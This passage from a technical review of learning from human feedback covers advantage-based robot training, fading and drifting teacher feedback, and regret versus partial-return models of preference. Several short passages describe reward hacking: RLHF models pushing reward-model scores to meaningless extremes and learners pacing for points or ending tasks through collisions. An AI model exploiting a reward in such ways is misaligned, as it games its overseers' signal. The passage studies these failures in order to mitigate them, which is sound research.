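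The design of the robots' policies is another reason. COACH needs the gradient of an action's log-probability, but many current robots generate their movements by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action step by step and doesn't readily provide that probability. Amin and colleagues avoided this problem by training their laundry-folding robots with advantage tags, which worked much better than a policy-gradient method in their comparisons.

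The team trained the value function behind those tags on labels of success or failure. It averages over all the data so far, including demonstrations, corrections and attempts by older policies. An action's advantage therefore shows whether it was better than average for that mixture, which may be a lower standard than the robot's current behaviour.

Corrections are the exception. The team tags them all as positive, so a person's decision to intervene stands in for the advantage. That decision plausibly reflects a judgement of the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that people step in when a robot's progress stalls, which suggests that they compare what it is doing with what they expect. But the same analysis found that people's corrections are often suboptimal, so a well-timed intervention can still contain poor movements.

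People may correct a robot consistently in one direction of movement and erratically in another. *BEE* (2026) therefore predicts both the correction and its variability, and keeps the policy close to the human's action only in the directions where people are consistent.

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking people for an advantage. Annotators look at two moments in a recording and mark whether the robot made progress (+1), went backwards (−1) or did neither (0) between them. The team chose these labels because annotators find it hard to agree on an exact percentage of progress. A model learns to predict the labels, then adds up its predictions to draw a progress curve for each recording.

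The policy learns by imitating the recordings, with more weight on stretches where the curve rises quickly. A stretch with an average gain gets a weight of 0.5, and a stretch whose gain is at least two standard deviations below average gets 0. After training on 972 recordings of towel folding, about 20 hours, the robot succeeded 99.4% of the time on an eight-stage task.

Mao and colleagues call the labels "relative advantage", but unlike the advantage in COACH, they don't depend on the policy. An annotator should mark a slow, clumsy fold as progress whether the robot is a beginner or can already do better. Only the weights involve a comparison, because they measure each stretch against the other recordings. Since no weight is negative, the robot ignores bad actions instead of learning to avoid them.

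Researchers who still collect live scores often turn them into something other than an advantage. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) trains a critic to predict the teacher's feedback, then adjusts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. This combines TAMER's prediction with an actor-critic learner. Zhang and colleagues added their trainers' ratings to the game's reward, arguing that treating feedback as a value makes it hard to combine with a reward the environment already provides. MacGlashan and colleagues expected COACH to be easy to combine with such rewards but left this for future work.

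Language models usually get their advantages from a learned value as well. In a common form of fine-tuning, an algorithm called PPO uses a critic to estimate how much better the reward model's score for an answer is than expected. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) adds a second comparison before the critic. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

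reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

An answer that scores the same as the reference answer gets 0.5, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Going from four points ahead to five adds only about 0.01, so the model gains little by pushing the score to extremes, where it may no longer reflect quality. The reference answer comes from the model as it was before this training, so its standard stays fixed while the model improves. The critic, which PPO keeps updating, measures each answer against what the model can do now.

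## Feedback that drifts, thins out or stops

Suppose the kitchen robot's teacher praised it all last week for putting the glass on the worktop and has said nothing about it this week. The teacher may have raised their standard and now want the glass in the cupboard. They may still approve of the worktop but no longer bother to say so, or they may be on holiday.

Drift is a change in the teacher's standard, and decay is a fall in how often the teacher responds. In both cases, and when the teacher leaves, the robot receives praise followed by silence, but the right reaction differs. After drift, the robot should give last week's praise less weight because it is out of date. After decay, or once the teacher has left, it should hold on to that praise, which is still correct and may be the last it gets.

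### Cobot's falling feedback

Cobot was a chat agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a "roll call", a word game that users could join. Users could reward or punish it at any time. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that over five months in 2000 the agent took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty.

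Cobot learned what its most active teachers liked, but its average reward fell over the five months, which would be a sign of failure in an ordinary reinforcement learner. User M, one of those teachers, gave feedback on 594 actions and strongly preferred roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them 99% of the time. User S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random. Both users gave less feedback over time.

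Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) plot the average reward in two ways in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*. One curve subtracts punishments from rewards, and the other adds them to show the total amount of feedback. Both curves fell. If users had only switched from praise to punishment, the total would have stayed the same, so they must have been responding less often or less strongly.

The team offers two explanations. Users' tastes may have drifted, because people in LambdaMOO valued novelty and often grew irritated by features they had once enjoyed. Or users may have been satisfied and seen no need to reward correct behaviour or punish an occasional mistake. The team cites M and S as strong evidence of satisfaction, but a user who has heard little except roll calls for weeks may instead be bored. The curves also seem to average over all of Cobot's actions, including those it took while a user was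 away, so M would appear to give less feedback if M logged in less often.

A learner could mistake the effect of context for drift. Another user, O, particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several. Cobot could learn this because its state included a record of recent roll calls. Without that record, O's opinion of roll calls would have seemed to change from day to day for no reason.

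Most users stopped giving feedback long before Cobot could have satisfied them. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most users Cobot's policy stayed close to random. The designers had expected people to lose interest quickly if their training had no visible effect, and with fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month, it often had none. Feedback can therefore fall either because the learner is doing well or because it isn't learning.

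### Why teachers go quiet

Three common explanations for the decline in feedback are that the teacher is tired, that the teacher is satisfied, and that feedback follows the advantage, which shrinks as a good action becomes a habit (the tactic of diminishing returns). All three predict less praise for an improving learner, so observing one can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for a learner that doesn't improve and for a good learner that makes a mistake.

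| Explanation | Learner stays equally poor throughout | Good learner makes one mistake late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Feedback falls anyway | Probably silence |
| Satisfaction | Feedback continues | Silence, with feedback returning if the mistakes go on |
| Shrinking advantage | Feedback continues | An immediate and strong scolding |

The last row follows from the kitchen robot example, where the penalty for using the sink was far larger once the robot usually used the cupboard. If feedback follows the advantage, praise fades while criticism of rare mistakes gets harsher. A researcher could test this with scripted learners, as in the virtual dog experiment, by inserting one mistake after a long run of good behaviour, and then a series of mistakes.

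Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, ran two experiments that come fairly close to such a test. Students trained a TAMER learner to play Tetris by pressing keys to reward or punish each placement. In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were training it, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording. Some of the researchers expected the students to give much less feedback once the learner was doing reasonably well.

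The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their learners did about equally well. The frequency data were 4.7 times as likely if the groups did not differ as under the alternative the team tested. This is evidence against one version of the satisfaction explanation, in which teachers stop because they think their job is done. But the team told everyone to press a key whenever the learner made a good or bad move, which kept feedback frequent and gave it little chance to decline.

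In the second experiment, students were asked to respond only when they felt it was necessary, and some of the learners were programmed to behave worse when feedback became rare. The learner kept a running measure of how often the student had responded, giving most weight to the last few moves. If a student who had responded to every move then missed one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2. The lower it fell, the more likely the learner was to choose a move it predicted the student would dislike. Of the 79 students, 30 trained a learner that misbehaved in this way, and 19 trained one that always chose the move it thought best. The other 30 trained learners whose misbehaviour depended on somebody else's feedback, so that the effect of misbehaviour in response to silence could be separated from the effect of misbehaviour in general.

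Across all the students, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at the 36 students whose learners had become reasonably good, because misbehaviour is hard to notice in a learner that plays badly. Among these, students whose learners reacted to silence gave more feedback than those whose learners always chose the best move, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

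Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can win a teacher's attention. If so, fatigue can't fully explain why feedback decays, because the students who were teaching could still give feedback when they saw a reason to. Satisfaction and a shrinking advantage both predict this result, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Misbehaviour is a poor remedy for decay in any case, because across all the students, the learners that always chose the best move ended up significantly better at Tetris than those in either of the other groups.

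The experiment with the shape-sorting robot arm also gave evidence against fatigue in short sessions. Surveys are less clear about how the balance of praise and blame changes. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people give less feedback over time and that less of it is positive, but they also cite a finding that people give more positive feedback when they notice the learner improving.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared people who judged the learner's actions with people who told it what to do, and found that those giving instructions helped for longer, gave more advice per attempt and were more accurate. A designer worried about feedback tailing off might therefore do better to ask teachers for instructions instead of judgments than to model their silence.

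### Faces that become less expressive

Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) found in *REACT* that the feedback a learner reads from people's faces can fade too, even though people don't need to press anything to give it. In their first dataset, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot. In the third and fourth games, the robot crossed to the person's side of the screen three times to help. In the fifth and sixth, it crossed once, after clearing its own side. Software measured each person's facial muscle activity during these visits.

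People were significantly more expressive during the visits in games three and four than during those in games five and six. The change in the robot's behaviour could explain this, because people may react differently to help that comes only at the end. But expressiveness also fell significantly between the first visit of game three and the last visit of game four, which is a better comparison because the robot was following the same strategy in both.

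In the second dataset, 40 people sat for a robot photographer that told jokes, gave instructions or moved before each of six photographs. Their expressiveness tended to rise within each series of four actions leading up to a photograph, but it fell slightly over the 24 actions as a whole, though that correlation was weak. So a muted reaction late in a session may mean the same as a lively one at the start, and a model trained on short clips would not capture that. The study didn't analyse whether the players' key presses declined in the same way.

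### What a learner does with silence

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned from steady praise to predict feedback of 1 for using the cupboard and 0.5 for using the worktop, and the teacher then stops responding.

If the robot uses a version of TAMER that records silence as 0, it will forget what it has learned. Suppose it moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new signal. After it uses the cupboard seven times in silence, its prediction for the cupboard is down to 0.48 and it goes back to the worktop. Silence then lowers the prediction for the worktop too, so the robot alternates between the two while both predictions sink towards zero.

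Advise ignores silence, so the robot would go on using the cupboard. That is right if the teacher is satisfied or has left, but if the teacher has raised their standard, the robot won't learn this until they give feedback again.

COACH treats silence as a sign that the action was about as good as usual, so here too the robot keeps behaving as before. This is correct when a teacher's praise fades as the robot improves, but not when the teacher has left, because a robot that started dropping glasses would also get no feedback and would carry on.

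A learner that infers a feedback strategy may mistake an absent teacher's silence for approval or disapproval.

### Letting the feedback fade

When the task has its own reward, the learner can use feedback as a head start and then do without it. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, train two separate networks. One estimates Q-values, Q̂, from the task's reward, and the other predicts the teacher's feedback, Ĥ, as Deep TAMER does. The learner combines them only when it chooses an action:

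a = argmax [α_q Q̂(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)]

Both weights start at 1. After every step, the learner multiplies α_h by 0.9999, so the influence of feedback halves about every 6,900 steps. When the teacher leaves, the learner can still use its prediction of their feedback for a while, but it gradually comes to rely on the task's own reward instead.

The team tested this with a simulated teacher that gave +1 when the learner moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. The teacher's response arrived at once 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time, while the learner assumed that all three delays were equally likely. The teacher also missed some responses at random, and in some tests it stopped responding permanently after 30 attempts. The learner had to cross an eight-by-eight maze or, in a taxi game, pick up and deliver a passenger. The results are averages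 over 30 runs, excluding the extremes.

Adding the feedback to the task's reward helped only when there was no delay. With delay, the learner did about as well as one with no feedback. Deep TAMER did especially badly when feedback was infrequent, and it stopped improving once the teacher left. DQN-TAMER did best in all the tests where feedback stopped. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to find its way through a maze from a real person's facial expressions, although the software mistook approval for disapproval, or the reverse, about 15% of the time.

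The weight on the teacher's feedback, α_h, fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the teacher is still there. Its value when the teacher leaves depends on how long the attempts have been. If the 30 attempts took 100 steps each, α_h would still be 0.74, but if they all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, it would be 0.05. The simulated teacher's standard never changed, so the tests cover decay and departure but not drift. Without a reward from the task, the learner would have no other signal to learn from as the feedback fades.

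### A stand-in for the teacher

Another option is to train a model to keep giving feedback after the teacher leaves. In GUIDE, where trainers rate the learner continuously by moving a mouse, Zhang and colleagues add each score to the game's own reward. At the same time, they train a neural network to predict the score from what the learner sees and does. They train it on four-fifths of the attempts and use the rest to check that it hasn't just memorised its training data. When the person stops, the network supplies the scores.

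The scores run from −1 to 1. In the two maze games, the learner loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the target. Even the highest score therefore only cancels the point lost on a step, so the learner can't gain points by wandering about to collect praise, as the robot in the corridor could.

Each of the 50 participants guided a learner for ten minutes, and the stand-in then took over for another ten. In the maze games, success rates were up to 30 percentage points higher than for the same algorithm without human feedback, and the learners reached that algorithm's final level in half the time. In bowling, the difference was small. The study doesn't show how much the stand-in contributed, because the team examined its predictions on new attempts but didn't report a comparison in which training continued without it.

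The stand-in also assumes that a teacher's score depends only on the state and the action, but Zhang and colleagues themselves write that people's criteria often change during training. If a teacher scored the same behaviour 0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the ninth, the network will learn to give about 0.2, which doesn't match the teacher's standard at either time. A teacher who has stopped paying attention may also leave the mouse where it is. Because the mouse always has a position, the network will still receive a score and learn from it as if it were a considered judgement.

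*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the scores from those 50 people and tries to remove the drift. It assumes that a person's standard changes little within a few seconds, so it compares every pair of segments within a window of ten consecutive segments of behaviour, which covers five seconds. The segment with the higher score wins, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), they tie. Each window gives 45 comparisons. Because a new window starts at every segment, ten minutes of scores yield about 10,800 different pairs, and the pairs closest in time appear several times. A model then learns a reward that agrees with these comparisons.

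Suppose that early in the session a teacher gives 0.6 for heading towards the treasure and 0.4 for standing still, and later, with higher expectations, gives 0.1 and −0.1. A network trained on the raw scores would learn that standing still early on was better than heading for the treasure later. The comparisons rank heading for the treasure higher in both periods, because the whole scale has moved but the order has stayed the same. If the teacher changed their mind about which behaviour was better, the early and late comparisons would contradict each other.

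A second version trains one model for each of the 50 people and has every model vote on every pair. The share of votes becomes the label, so a pair that splits the models 30 to 20 is labeled 0.6 instead of a clear win. A final model then learns from these labels.

After human guidance ended, the learners trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, comparisons within windows beat GUIDE's predicted scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Voting did best with both groups, and in the two maze games it beat rewards that experts had designed by hand. Training one model on everybody's comparisons worked well in bowling but did not beat voting in either maze.

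*Pref-GUIDE* offers weaker evidence that the teachers' standards drifted. The team found pairs of nearly identical clips, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. Random error would also produce such pairs, whereas drift would tend to move the scores for similar clips in one direction over the session. Better evidence is that performance fell noticeably when the team removed the windows and compared scores from any two moments in the session. This suggests that a person's scores are less comparable the further apart in time they are, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a rising standard, tiredness or the learner's own improvement.

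### Preferences that change over months

Developers of language models gather comparisons over months or years, from a changing group of people. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that the usual training methods treat a change of preference as noise and give old and new comparisons equal weight. Their method, NS-DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO computes a loss for each comparison, which is high if the model favours the answer that people rejected. NS-DPO multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by

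γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent comparisons have a weight of 1, and older ones count for less.

Suppose users preferred long answers for eight months and then short ones for four, with the same number of comparisons each month. Ordinary DPO would give the old preference twice the weight of the new one. With γ at 0.8 per month, the last four months carry 63% of the weight, so the model learns to write short answers. With γ at 0.9 they carry only 48%, so it still learns to write long ones. The right value depends on how fast preferences change, which the developer has to guess. A low γ also discounts old comparisons about matters on which nobody has changed their mind, such as whether a sum is correct.

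Son and colleagues proved a limit on how far their method, NS-DPO, can fall short of the best policy, for a simple class of models and a bounded amount of drift. In their experiments, it significantly outperformed methods that ignore time when preferences changed, and matched ordinary DPO when they didn't. But they simulated the drift, for instance by labelling older data with one reward model and newer data with another. Real preferences may change on some topics and not others, and a single γ can't represent that.

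Other researchers worry more that models will forget too much. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes methods for training a model on new preferences while protecting what it learned from old ones. For example, CPPO reweights the training data to balance improvement against stability, and LifeAlign condenses recent preferences into a long-term memory. The survey argues that old preferences are commitments as well as information, so developers have to decide which values to keep, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. Discounting feedback by age automatically favours the newest preferences.

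That rule is questionable when the change may not be real. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises treating preferences from a single session as a stable target. Someone who answers a moral question differently a month later may have changed their view, or may have been unsure both times. A learner should follow a change of view, but should average over the answers of someone who is unsure. Two answers aren't enough to tell these cases apart, but asking the same person several times can help, because a changed view should stay changed while an unsure person goes back and forth.

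People may also judge an answer differently once they have acted on it. Advice that sounded excellent at first may turn out badly, even though the person's standard hasn't changed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation miss this and favour whatever wins immediate approval. Giving more weight to recent ratings would not help, because those also come from people who haven't yet seen the results. Developers would have to ask people again after they have acted on the answer.

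## Comparisons of two behaviours: return or regret

Comparisons avoid part of the problem of drifting standards, because the teacher judges both behaviours at the same time. But it isn't obvious what people are comparing. Someone who prefers one clip of a robot to another may be adding up what the robot gained in each, or judging how well it acted. A learner has to assume one or the other, and if it assumes wrongly, it can learn never to finish its task.

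### The logistic choice model

Most methods for learning from comparisons give each short stretch of behaviour, or segment, a score f. They assume that people usually choose the segment with the higher score and make more mistakes when the scores are close. For two segments σ₁ and σ₂,

P(teacher prefers σ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(σ₂) − f(σ₁)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, two points to 88% and four points to 98%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, economists and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and machine learning researchers often call it a Boltzmann model. Lindner and El-Assady criticised this model for allowing only for random error.

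To learn from a set of comparisons, the learner adjusts f until the teacher's actual choices are as probable as possible. For each comparison it tries to reduce

loss = −log P(the choice the teacher made)

The formula works for any score, so it leaves open what f measures.

### Partial return and regret

The usual answer is the **partial return**, the sum of the rewards the learner collected within the segment. Christiano and colleagues popularised this choice in 2017, and most later work has followed it.

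The alternative is **regret**, which measures how far the segment fell short of the best that the learner could have done:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the segment, and V* and Q* are values under the best possible policy. Each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. People who judge by regret prefer the segment with less regret, so f is minus the regret.

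When actions have predictable results, the intermediate values cancel out:

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Suppose a robot in a long corridor loses 1 point for every move until it reaches the charger, with no discounting. From k tiles away, its highest possible return is −k. The robot starts five tiles away and makes two moves.

| Segment | Distance at the end | Partial return | Regret |
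|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the charger | 3 | −2 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | 7 | −2 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The first segment is the best available and the second is a blunder, but they have the same partial return. People who judged by partial return would choose between them at random, while people who judged by regret would choose the first segment 98% of the time.

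Partial return can also favour the worse segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one car speeding towards a brick wall and another escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first segment ends before the impact, so it contains no penalty and has the higher partial return.

Chance complicates the definition of regret. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Under the definition above, the purchase is a mistake either way. Under the simplified formula, which uses the actual outcome, a win would count in the buyer's favour. Researchers call the result of the simplified formula, with its sign reversed, the change in expected return.

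### What people's choices show

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on online workers who had learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The team presented rewards as dollars and told the workers to aim for the best financial outcome. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the task. Each move cost 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1.

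Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The team discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed people who scored badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

On preferences held back for testing, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, which means it gave the workers' answers a typical probability of about 57%. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 (about 54%), and a coin toss would have 0.69 (about 50%). Regret was the better predictor, but neither model was very good. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because neither model can predict an answer of "same".

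In a second, more direct analysis, the team took pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount and checked whether people's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened during each segment. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so partial return alone can't explain the choices.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since people told to maximise a van's total earnings have a good reason to look at where it ends up. But the team had designed the map so that the best route was hard to see, which should have made regret harder to judge.

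The team also used the preferences to learn reward functions and calculated the best policy for each. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The team had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, which produced policies worse than acting at random without them. The regret model was slower to train because it has to re-estimate the best policy's values every time the learned reward changes.

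### Which reward functions the choices can reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that regret-based preferences are enough to recover the right behaviour. If people judged by regret and compared every possible pair of segments without limit, any reward function that fitted their choices perfectly would have the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof relies on the fact that only optimal segments have zero regret. If two reward functions rank all segments in the same order, the same segments come first under both, so the same actions are best under both.

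When people compare behaviours by partial return, the learner is not guaranteed to find the best action. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but the safe one would be better if the prize were 9. People who judged by partial return and made no mistakes would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner could not work out from their choices which action to take. Random mistakes would help, because the learner could use their frequency to infer how far apart the rewards are.

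A second problem, which people's mistakes don't help solve, is that adding the same number to every reward leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. In the corridor, a reward of +1 per move fits people's choices exactly as well as −1 per move, but a robot that earns 1 for every move does best by never reaching the charger.

A third problem is that a single-step segment has the same partial return at any discount factor, so comparisons of such segments can't show how much the teacher cares about the future.

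These results show what a designer would learn from each kind of judgement. They give designers a reason to want teachers who judge by regret, but they are not evidence that teachers judge that way.

### Mistaking optimal advantage for reward

If people do judge by regret, many existing systems have been learning something other than what their designers intended. A standard reward learner assigns each step a number so that the totals explain the teacher's choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when those choices follow regret, the numbers are optimal advantages. The learner then treats them as rewards and maximises their sum.

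This does no harm if the optimal advantages are exact. In the corridor, a step towards the charger has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. From any tile, a robot can collect at most 0, which it gets by always moving towards the charger. The same holds in any task, because the best action in every state has an optimal advantage of zero.

These numbers are easier to learn from than the original rewards. They equal the original rewards plus a potential-based bonus with V* as the potential, so the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. In simulations, an ordinary reinforcement learner needed less experience with them than with the original rewards.

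Problems arise when the learned numbers are only approximate. As before, adding a constant to all of them leaves the comparisons unchanged, so they don't force the best action's number to be zero. Suppose every number in the corridor comes out 1.5 too high. A step forward now earns +1.5 and a step back −0.5, so each round trip gains 1 point and the robot scores highest by pacing back and forth for ever. If every number is 1.5 too low, every move loses points and the robot will try to end the task as quickly as possible. A delivery van that is far from its destination but next to a sheep might then hit the sheep, because a collision also ends the task.

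Knox and colleagues compared learners that maximised these numbers as rewards with learners that took the action with the highest number in each state. TAMER uses its predictions of feedback in the second way. Adding the same constant to every number doesn't change which action such a learner takes. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the learner could gain or lose by going round in a loop.

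The problem also shrinks if some segments continue past the end of the task, with extra steps in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. These extra steps give the learner a fixed point to compare with. In the simulations, they moved the best action's number closer to zero, but not all the way.

### The implication for language models

The 2023 paper reinterprets language-model fine-tuning. Developers usually train a model to maximise the score of each answer separately, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If the score is a reward, a zero discount factor is hard to justify in a conversation with several turns, because a clarifying question may lead to a much better answer later.

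If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct whatever the discount factor. The training code stays the same, but its correctness no longer depends on ignoring later turns.

This is an elegant explanation of why the usual method could work, but the researchers didn't test it on language models. It holds only if annotators judge an answer by how it will affect the rest of the conversation. The chatbot users who gave no thumbs-up to early clarifying questions apparently didn't judge that way, but paid annotators comparing two answers may think further ahead.

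Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that developers can safely assume partial return. Even with the extra steps, the learned numbers often gave the learner too strong or too weak an incentive to finish.

### A fixed standard or a moving one

Regret compares each action with the best possible policy, so the standard stays the same as the learner improves. COACH assumes that feedback reflects an action's advantage over the learner's current policy, which is a standard that rises as the learner improves.

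A learner often can't tell from comparisons which standard a teacher is using. When both actions start from the same state, the teacher subtracts the same value from each, so the difference between them stays the same. In the kitchen, the worktop scores 5 points more than the sink under either standard. The two standards lead to different choices only if the segments start in different states or if what the learner does afterwards matters.

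Dandekar and colleagues describe a gamble in which the risky action is better than the safe one only if the learner's next choice is right. The best policy always chooses correctly, so the risky action has lower regret. But if the learner usually chose wrongly, a teacher who judged by the learner's current policy would prefer the safe action.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) base their model of preferences on the current policy, because teachers may not know the best policy and so can't measure anything against it. The teacher scores a segment by adding the return they would expect from the policy they are watching to the rewards in the segment. The algorithm asks several people about each pair of segments and converts the share who prefer the first into a difference in score, which it uses to improve the policy without a reward model. The method depends more on people's forecasts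 when the segments are shorter.

People can also be wrong about how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The teacher believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers to see it go left. The robot knows that the left side is a dead end. If it assumes that the teacher knows this too and judges by regret, it will conclude that there must be a large reward on the left.

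Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds the teacher's own estimate of future rewards to the partial return:

f = partial return + V(end)

Here V can be wrong. The learner fits the rewards and V separately, so the mistaken belief about the left side goes into V and the reward stays on the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the rewards recovered this way match the teacher's goals, as long as the teacher imagines the future consistently.

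Unlike regret, the bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the value of the starting state. Suppose one robot starts next to the charger and steps away from it, while another starts nine tiles away and steps closer. Someone who judged by bootstrapped return and understood the corridor would prefer the first robot's behaviour, because it is still much nearer the charger. Someone who judged by regret would prefer the second's, because it made the right move. Comparisons like this would show whether people allow for a bad start.

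The workers who judged the delivery van had no record of the learner's behaviour to go by, so their answers don't show whether people compare behaviour with the best policy or the learner's current one. To find out, researchers could show participants different records of a learner's behaviour, then ask them all to choose between the same two clips. Their choices shouldn't depend on the record if they judge by regret, but should switch in cases like the gamble if they judge by the current policy. Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about an agent's ability do change people's preferences, which counts against a completely fixed standard. But those people may have been thinking about how the agent would act after training. To test for this, researchers could tell some participants that a poor learner will soon become an excellent one.

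### From comparisons straight to a policy

The regret model's need to keep recalculating the best policy's values made it impractical for anything but small tasks. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to avoid this. They use a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the learner for keeping its choices random as well as for doing the task. In this version, the optimal advantage and the best policy are two forms of the same thing:

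A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

The number α controls how much randomness is worth. If people judge by regret, their choices depend on sums of A*, so the learner can put its own policy's log-probabilities in the choice model instead:

f(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(a|s)

Training then adjusts the policy until it predicts the teacher's choices, without using a reward function, a value function or trial and error.

For a single decision with α = 1, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the cupboard to the worktop is

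π(cupboard) / [π(cupboard) + π(worktop)]

A robot that chooses the cupboard 40% of the time and the worktop 35% therefore predicts that teachers will prefer the cupboard 53% of the time. If they actually prefer it 90% of the time, training will make the robot nine times as likely to choose the cupboard as the worktop. Direct preference optimisation, the method for language models described earlier, is the special case in which each segment is one step long and both segments start from the same state.

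This also solves the problem of the arbitrary constant. A policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so the learner can't raise all of its implied advantages at once.

Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal policy if people judge by regret and give unlimited comparisons. With a limited number, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some of them assign high probability to actions that never appeared in the data. The team therefore gives less weight to the rejected segments, which keeps the policy closer to the behaviour in the data.

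In simulations of six robot-arm tasks, the method usually did better than learning a reward first and then maximising it. When given the positions of objects directly, it succeeded more often on five of the six tasks. When given camera images, it trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a program labelled the comparisons by calculating regret, so the simulations show only that the method works when comparisons reflect regret, as it assumes.

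The results with human comparisons were mixed. Across four datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 comparisons each, the method was clearly best on one and clearly worst on another, where it scored 48 and the alternatives scored 72 and 77. The team suspects that the person who labelled the dataset where it did worst followed a planned set of rules instead of judging by regret. If so, the same problem could arise in practice, because real annotators often work from written rules too.

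Later robotics research has adopted the idea. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning because that method avoids both the doubtful assumption about partial return and the difficulty of a separate reinforcement learning stage. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses an advantage-based choice model to adjust diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movements by removing noise from a random signal in several steps. The probability of a whole movement is hard to calculate directly, but the probability of each step is known. RoDiF multiplies the step probabilities together and trains the policy on comparisons much as direct preference optimisation does.

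People usually compare whole attempts, so RoDiF also assumes that every step of the preferred attempt was better than the matching step of the other one. Contrastive preference learning doesn't need this assumption because it compares totals, so a good segment can include a bad step.

In five simulated tasks, RoDiF made robots more likely to do things in a chosen way, such as passing an obstacle on the left. The share of attempts that passed on the left rose from 20% to 88%, but in a block-sorting task the share done in the chosen way rose only from 23% to 38%. The method also tolerates some wrong labels by not requiring the policy to agree with every comparison. With 30% of the labels reversed, the final shares were 84% and 33%. In the obstacle task, however, the team chose the tolerance to suit the number of errors it had introduced.

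The team made these comparisons by sorting recorded attempts into preferred and rejected ones and pairing them. Passing on the left was a matter of style rather than a better decision, so the results don't show whether people judge by regret.

### Changing the teachers instead

Designers can also try to make teachers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first showed people each segment's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. They then trained other groups to calculate one of these quantities and judge by it, sometimes testing them on a different game about a spaceship. Finally, they changed only the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judging by partial return,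 or which one "reflects better decision-making" to encourage judging by regret.

In a final experiment, the van could enter tunnels that came out at random places. A good decision could now lead to a bad outcome, so the team also asked which path people would prefer "to start with", to try to get them to judge by the change in expected return.

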